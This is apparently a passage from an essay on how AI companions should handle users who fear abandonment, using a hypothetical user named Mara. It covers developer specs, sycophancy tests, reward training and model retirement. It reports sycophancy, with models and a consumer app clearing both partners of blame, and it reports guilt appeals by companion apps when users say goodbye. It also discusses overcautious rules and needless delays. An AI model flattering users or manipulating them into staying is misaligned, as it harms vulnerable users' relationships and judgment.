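Researchers could test the claim the next time a company announces that it will retire a model. In the two weeks before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, for instance, they could have measured users' fear of abandonment, their moods and how much they saw other people. They could then have followed these users for several months, alongside similar users of a model that wasn't being retired. If the claim is right, the gap in distress between the two groups should be widest among those who most feared abandonment at the start.

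## Which kinds of consistency alignment should aim for

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. If people with unstable relationships lack steadiness, it can seem obvious that developers should aim for as much of it as possible. The argument has three premises:

1. People with unstable relationships gain from predictability.
2. An AI can supply it.
3. They lose nothing important by getting it from an AI.

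### The argument for maximal consistency

The first premise holds for some kinds of predictability. DBT patients can learn from a therapist who follows the same rule every time they call. But caregivers who predictably reject an infant's distress tend to have avoidant children. The most predictable chatbot De Freitas and colleagues tested, which did arithmetic and corrected grammar, did not significantly change users' loneliness.

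An AI can answer at any hour and reassure people indefinitely. It is much worse at keeping its standards steady, as the two-partner test showed, and an update or an emotional conversation can change its character.

The third premise does not hold for reassurance and agreement. Someone who gets the same comforting answer every night may never learn that she could have coped without it. People who discussed a quarrel with an agreeable AI were less willing to apologize than people who discussed one with a critical AI.

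The argument sounds convincing because each premise is true of some kind of consistency. But stable standards, which would probably help Mara a lot, are hard to build. Developers can easily build uniform reassurance, but it is probably bad for her. They therefore have to decide about each kind of consistency separately. This doesn't justify an erratic AI, which would hurt her more often and might be harder to leave.

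### What to hold fixed and what to let vary

| Property | What developers should do | How they could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Dependable availability | Hold it fixed | Share of messages answered, and pressure on users who say goodbye |
| Stable character | Hold values fixed, let tone vary, limit changes between versions | The same questions before and after an emotional conversation or an update |
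| Stable standards | Hold them fixed | The same facts from each partner, told calmly and angrily |
| Nonjudgment | Never reject or belittle the user, but criticize conduct when the facts call for it | Separate scores for disagreement and contempt |
| Uniform response | Let responses vary by a steady rule | The same question repeated with and without new information |

The case for constant availability rests mostly on what users say they value. The experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks is weak evidence against it, because the participants had volunteered to stop and mostly used AI for work. Cutting Mara off at midnight would be riskier, because everyone she knows may be asleep. A developer worried about overuse can keep the AI available and change what it says on her tenth visit of the evening.

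She should also be able to leave easily. Developers could repeat the audit of how companion apps reply to goodbyes, using accounts with months of history, since De Freitas expects guilt appeals to work better on attached users.

An AI's tone can reasonably differ between helping with a recipe and talking to someone who is grieving, but its values shouldn't. To check, a developer could ask an AI the same questions in a fresh conversation and after an evening like Mara's, then have people who don't know which is which judge whether the same character wrote both sets of answers. The developer could compare an old model and its replacement in the same way. Activation capping might keep an AI's character stable, but it would also do this if the character were bad.

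Safety measures can make an AI's character less stable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This may protect someone in a crisis, but the AI's manner could also change just after they have confided in it. A developer could reduce the shock by telling the person about the switch and training both models to sound alike.

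Alignment should compromise least on stable standards, because an AI that tells both partners they were right can damage their relationship. The two-partner test can't detect a model that blames everybody, so a better test would ask the model to divide the blame. Suppose it tells Mara that 20% of the blame is hers and, given the same facts, tells her partner that 30% is his. Those figures add up to only 50%. They would add up to 100% if the model's standards were stable, and to more if it blamed everyone.

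A model that always splits the blame evenly would also score 100, so some test cases need a partner who is clearly more at fault, such as one who blocks the door. People should write or check the paired accounts, because automatic retellings can lose important details. The developer should also run the test in the consumer app, since API results can understate the problem.

The AI can be both nonjudgmental and honest if it criticizes what Mara did without belittling her or withdrawing from her. The experiments on apology suggest that it can do this and still be warm. Raters could score replies to people who were clearly at fault, giving one score for whether the reply told them so and another for contempt. Role-play is an exception, because a user who fears criticism may want to practice with the AI playing someone critical.

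Uniform response is the only property in the table that developers shouldn't aim for. They could test for it by replaying Mara's evening up to eleven o'clock and continuing it in two ways. In one, she repeats her question. In the other, she writes that her partner has just texted that he isn't coming back. The AI should respond differently to the two continuations, so one that always reassures her would fail. It should also respond in much the same way each time the developer reruns either continuation, which an erratic AI wouldn't do.

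### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic and OpenAI have published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both want some things to stay fixed and others to adapt.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's aims for its Claude models. Anthropic wants Claude's character and values to remain stable whether it is solving a technical problem or having a difficult emotional conversation, while its tone adapts. It doesn't want role-play or persistent pressure to change Claude's basic character. The January version still appears to be current.

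Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules. For example, they reject a rule of always recommending professional help when a conversation turns emotional. They worry that a model trained to do this even when it doesn't serve the user would learn more broadly that protecting itself from blame matters more than the person it is talking to.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but reliance is less acceptable if they want to improve their own skills. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to give it while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support.

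OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how firmly each part applies. Tone and style are defaults that can shift with hints from the user. Truthfulness and objectivity are firmer defaults, which change only if a user or developer explicitly asks. So Mara's fury at nine o'clock could make the AI blunter or gentler, but it shouldn't make the AI agree that her partner is a liar. OpenAI also commits to optimizing replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them.

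OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of the five values as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) interprets as leaving style more to users' preferences. This helps people who want the AI to change its manner more than people who want it to keep the manner they already know.

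Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a new OpenAI example that closely fits Mara's situation, in which a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. The email would be a hard case if the user had good reason to be angry.

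### Published results

OpenAI has tested how its models respond to people who may be too attached to them. It worked with more than 170 clinicians and wrote a guide that separates healthy use from warning signs, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. It then compared an updated version of GPT-5 with older models.

| Test of the updated GPT-5 | Compared with | Result |
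|---|---|---|
| Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 97% of replies complied, up from 50% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Estimate from real conversations | August version of GPT-5 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |

The improvement looks real, but it is hard to say how large it is. The clinicians used a different baseline from the automated grader, so the 42% and the 97% don't measure the same change. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on the sensitive topics they rated, so the 97% shows that the model followed OpenAI's guide, not that 97% of clinicians would approve of a typical reply. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations, so the 50% doesn't describe ordinary use.

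OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test for emotional reliance in which a language model grades replies. A reply passes if it contains nothing that OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence disallow. A bland reply could pass, and so could one that told an abused woman to go back to her partner for company, unless another rule disallowed it.

In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI promised to expand its testing of emotional impact and openly share what it learned. It has partly kept that promise. By the time of the *GPT-5.1* system card, emotional reliance was among its standard safety tests before a release. The main table of difficult-prompt tests in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has eight categories, including self-harm and gore, but not emotional reliance. The card also covers mental health tests with simulated users, which may overlap with emotional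 reliance. Even so, an outsider can't easily track the 97% figure from one model to the next.

Anthropic's results are also mixed. It halved Claude's sycophancy about relationships in a later model, but when Klem and Peters tested the consumer app after Anthropic published the constitution, the app still often cleared both people of blame.

Neither company claims to have reached its goals. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec, including that training can accidentally teach the wrong behavior and can't cover every situation. The published tests grade only what a model writes, so they don't show whether Mara is better off a month later, which is much harder to find out.

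### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues use the term alignment myopia for training models on people's immediate reactions, which miss slower harm.

A small calculation shows how this could turn a mild preference into a uniform response. Suppose raters compare two replies to Mara's message at 11:20. One reassures her again, and the other points out that nothing has changed since eleven. If 60% of the raters prefer reassurance, the usual method gives it a reward advantage of

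ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405.

In theory, training then multiplies the odds of the reassuring reply by *e*^(0.405/*β*), where *β* sets how strongly the developer holds the model to its earlier behavior. If the model gave each reply half the time before training and *β* is 0.1, the odds of reassurance rise to about 58 to 1. Mara now gets the reassuring reply 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred the other one. Actual training doesn't match this result exactly, and a larger *β* would shift the odds less.

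Suppose the developer also asks people a month later which reply served them better, and 70% choose the one that didn't reassure. Giving both ratings equal weight would reverse the result, and about 99% of the time the model would point out that nothing had changed. But it could still be responding the same way in every situation. To learn a steady rule, the model needs ratings that depend on the situation, such as whether this is Mara's first request or her twentieth in a month. Raters who see only one conversation can't tell which it is.

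Adding a longer-term measure helps only if it measures the right thing. Denton and colleagues cite recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, as a warning. Companies first optimized them for clicks and likes, then for longer-term goals, but often took continued use as proof that users were satisfied. Continued use would be a particularly bad measure of a companion's value, because someone may return every night out of dependence or stop because she has made up with her partner.

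Written principles aren't a complete solution either. Denton and colleagues point out that methods based on them rely less on ratings, but developers still generally apply these methods to isolated replies. A reassuring reply that complies with every principle when judged alone can still be wrong if the person has received similar reassurance every night for weeks.

The paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. It also acknowledges a serious practical problem. Diaries and surveys that follow people for months are expensive, and it is hard to tell whether the AI or something else in a person's life caused a change. Developers could start more cheaply by asking volunteers to rate a late-night conversation again the next afternoon. That wouldn't detect slow harm, but it would catch advice that people regret by the next day.

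### Practice, people, reassurance and retirement

Gradually harder practice looks promising, because trials of exposure therapy suggest people can learn from partners who can't really reject them. Mara could rehearse the morning call with a character who accepts her apology, then with one who is still angry, and finally with one who wants a few days apart. The AI should label the role-play clearly, so that she doesn't mistake the character's coldness for the AI's, and it should stop when she asks. It should also encourage her to make the actual call, since she could otherwise spend weeks rehearsing.

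Nobody has tested this kind of practice with people who fear abandonment. Researchers could compare it with practice that stays friendly, then ask partners to rate later quarrels without telling them which version was used. An AI shouldn't train someone to placate an abusive partner, however realistic the practice.

Some evidence also supports steering users toward people. Preparing with an AI made people more likely to have a difficult conversation, and first-year students became less lonely when they texted a peer. But how the AI does this matters. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who prefers talking to AI, ChatGPT explains that it is there to add to what people offer, not to replace it, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question is the best part, because the user could be shy or could live in a home where everyone shouts.

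If the AI gave the same reply every night, a user could learn to skip it. A specific suggestion would probably help more, such as that Mara call the sister she mentioned on Tuesday. The AI should suggest a call when there is someone safe to call and the hour is reasonable.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* objects that discouraging attachment to an AI is especially bad for people without other relationships. This is a fair objection to an AI that keeps such people at a distance, but not to one that keeps them company while helping them find a club or a support group.

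Developers could limit repeated reassurance by having the AI answer once, as honestly as possible, and then ask what has changed. If nothing has, the AI can refer back to its answer and help the person get through the next hour. This would be better than setting a maximum number of answers, because people can have good reasons to repeat a question. The first answer may have been unclear, or something may have happened since.

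The AI should never respond to a repeated question with silence, which someone who fears abandonment could easily experience as punishment. Mara could also choose the limit herself when she is calm, so that the AI would be keeping an agreement with her. The evidence for limits comes from treating anxiety and OCD, and no trial shows that an AI can apply them well. Some people who reach a limit may also just ask a different chatbot.

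Giving users notice before retiring a model is easier to justify, because it has very little downside for them. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice before OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, which is short for someone who talks to a model every night. A company could give three months' notice, offer the old and new models side by side, and let users take their saved notes with them. It could also explain plainly what will change and give people a chance to say goodbye, which many participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues chose to do.

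In the experiment on imagined updates, the option to return to the old version helped when a companion had turned cold but slightly increased mourning when nothing had changed, so companies shouldn't treat every minor update as a major event. They also can't always delay a change, because if the old model encourages self-harm, three more months of it would be worse than an abrupt ending. The best length of notice is unknown, but a company could randomly give some users two weeks and others three months, then compare how they cope.

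### Paternalism and other objections

All this may seem presumptuous, since Mara is an adult and didn't ask an AI to improve her character. Askell and colleagues treat flattery and fostering isolation as corrosive, but they also consider paternalism and moralizing disrespectful. They want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Denton and colleagues add that ideas of well-being differ between cultures, so developers who train for long-term welfare have to say whose welfare they mean and by which values they judge it.

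Much of the objection disappears once we distinguish disagreeing with Mara from restricting what she can do. Telling her that she was unfair doesn't stop her from doing anything, whereas refusing to help her write to her partner would. Like a friend, the AI can tell her she is making a mistake and still help her write the message.

The idea of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection is harder to apply to Mara than to someone whose considered opinions stay roughly the same. Her opinion of her partner on Friday may be the opposite of her opinion on Sunday, and she may sincerely endorse a different kind of help each time. The AI shouldn't assume that she is wiser when she is happier. It could ask her on several calm days what she wants from it and give most weight to the requests that don't change.

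Users may also want to choose a persona. Askell and colleagues let companies that build on Claude give it one, and there is little reason to stop adults from choosing a sarcastic or affectionate AI. A persona can change an AI's manner without changing its standards. If Mara asks it just to listen tonight, it can comfort her without giving a verdict, and that isn't sycophancy. It can also argue her side if she asks, as long as she knows it is doing that. An affectionate persona that claims to need her is a worse idea, since the surveys link problematic use among anxious users to seeing the AI as human-like.

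Another objection is that an AI can't diagnose anyone. This is true, and even detecting signs of a problem is hard when they are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and compares detecting such cases to testing for a rare disease. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag about 143 and wrongly flag about 999, so only about one in eight flagged users would show these signs.

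A developer therefore shouldn't use such a flag to restrict someone or treat her as ill. The flag could instead prompt the AI to do something that would be harmless to the other seven, such as asking whether she has anyone to talk to tomorrow. Most of the standard proposed here doesn't require a diagnosis. For example, the AI can detect that Mara has asked the same question twice even if it can't tell why.

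If Mara does mention a diagnosis, the AI could rely on it too much. Models that learned a user was autistic became more likely to advise staying home, and something similar could happen with BPD. An AI that associates BPD with fear of abandonment might doubt Mara's account when her partner really is leaving, or discount her fear when he is dangerous. But ignoring the diagnosis would discard useful information, especially if she is in DBT and wants help practicing its skills.

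The AI should therefore ask what she would like it to do differently, without changing its judgment of the facts. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's new guidance on context similarly, saying that the model should adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing. Developers could test this by sending the model the same story with and without the diagnosis. Whom it blames and what safety advice it gives should stay the same unless the diagnosis is relevant to them.

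### The five messages again

On the evening of the quarrel, the steady-rule AI already came close to this standard. Its replies are contingent because different facts would change them.

| Mara's message | The AI's reply | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00, hurt | Most people would be upset by a two-hour wait without a call | She says he does this to punish her |
| 9:00, calls him a liar | Her anger makes sense, but one late evening doesn't show that he has always used her | She describes earlier lies |
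| 10:00, asks whether to end it by text | Asks whether she feels safe and had thought of leaving before, then suggests waiting | She is afraid of him, or decided weeks ago |
| 11:00, asks whether he still loves her | It can't know, but he said he would call | He has sent her a message |
| 11:20, asks again | Nothing has changed, so what would help her get to the morning? | New information, or a sign that she may hurt herself |

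At eight, the AI doesn't have to bring up her remark that he never loved her, because waiting for a better moment isn't dishonest. But if she asks whether she did anything wrong, it should tell her that the remark was unfair.

The message at ten is the hardest. Suppose Mara says she feels safe, hadn't thought of leaving before and wants to send the text anyway. The AI can tell her once that she may see it differently tomorrow, and offer to keep the draft until then. If she still wants to send it, the decision is hers, and the AI should help her write a clear message without accusations she can't support. It shouldn't invent reasons to delay her or keep repeating the warning.

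If she is afraid of him, waiting could be dangerous, and so could texting him that she is leaving. The AI should stop advising her to sleep on it, ask whether she has somewhere safe to go that night, and help her contact a domestic violence service.

Mara's sister is asleep at 11:20, so telling Mara to call someone may be useless. The AI could suggest that she put the phone in another room, or offer to rehearse the morning call with her once, briefly. Either way, it answers if she writes again at midnight, and it keeps the answer short and kind if she asks the same question.

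Before the call, the AI could ask her what she expects to happen. She might predict that he will say the relationship is over. If he calls at nine, sounds tired and wants to talk about the dinner, she can compare that with her prediction. If he does say the relationship is over, the AI shouldn't tell her that her fear was irrational, because this time she was right. The AI can help her decide whom to tell first.
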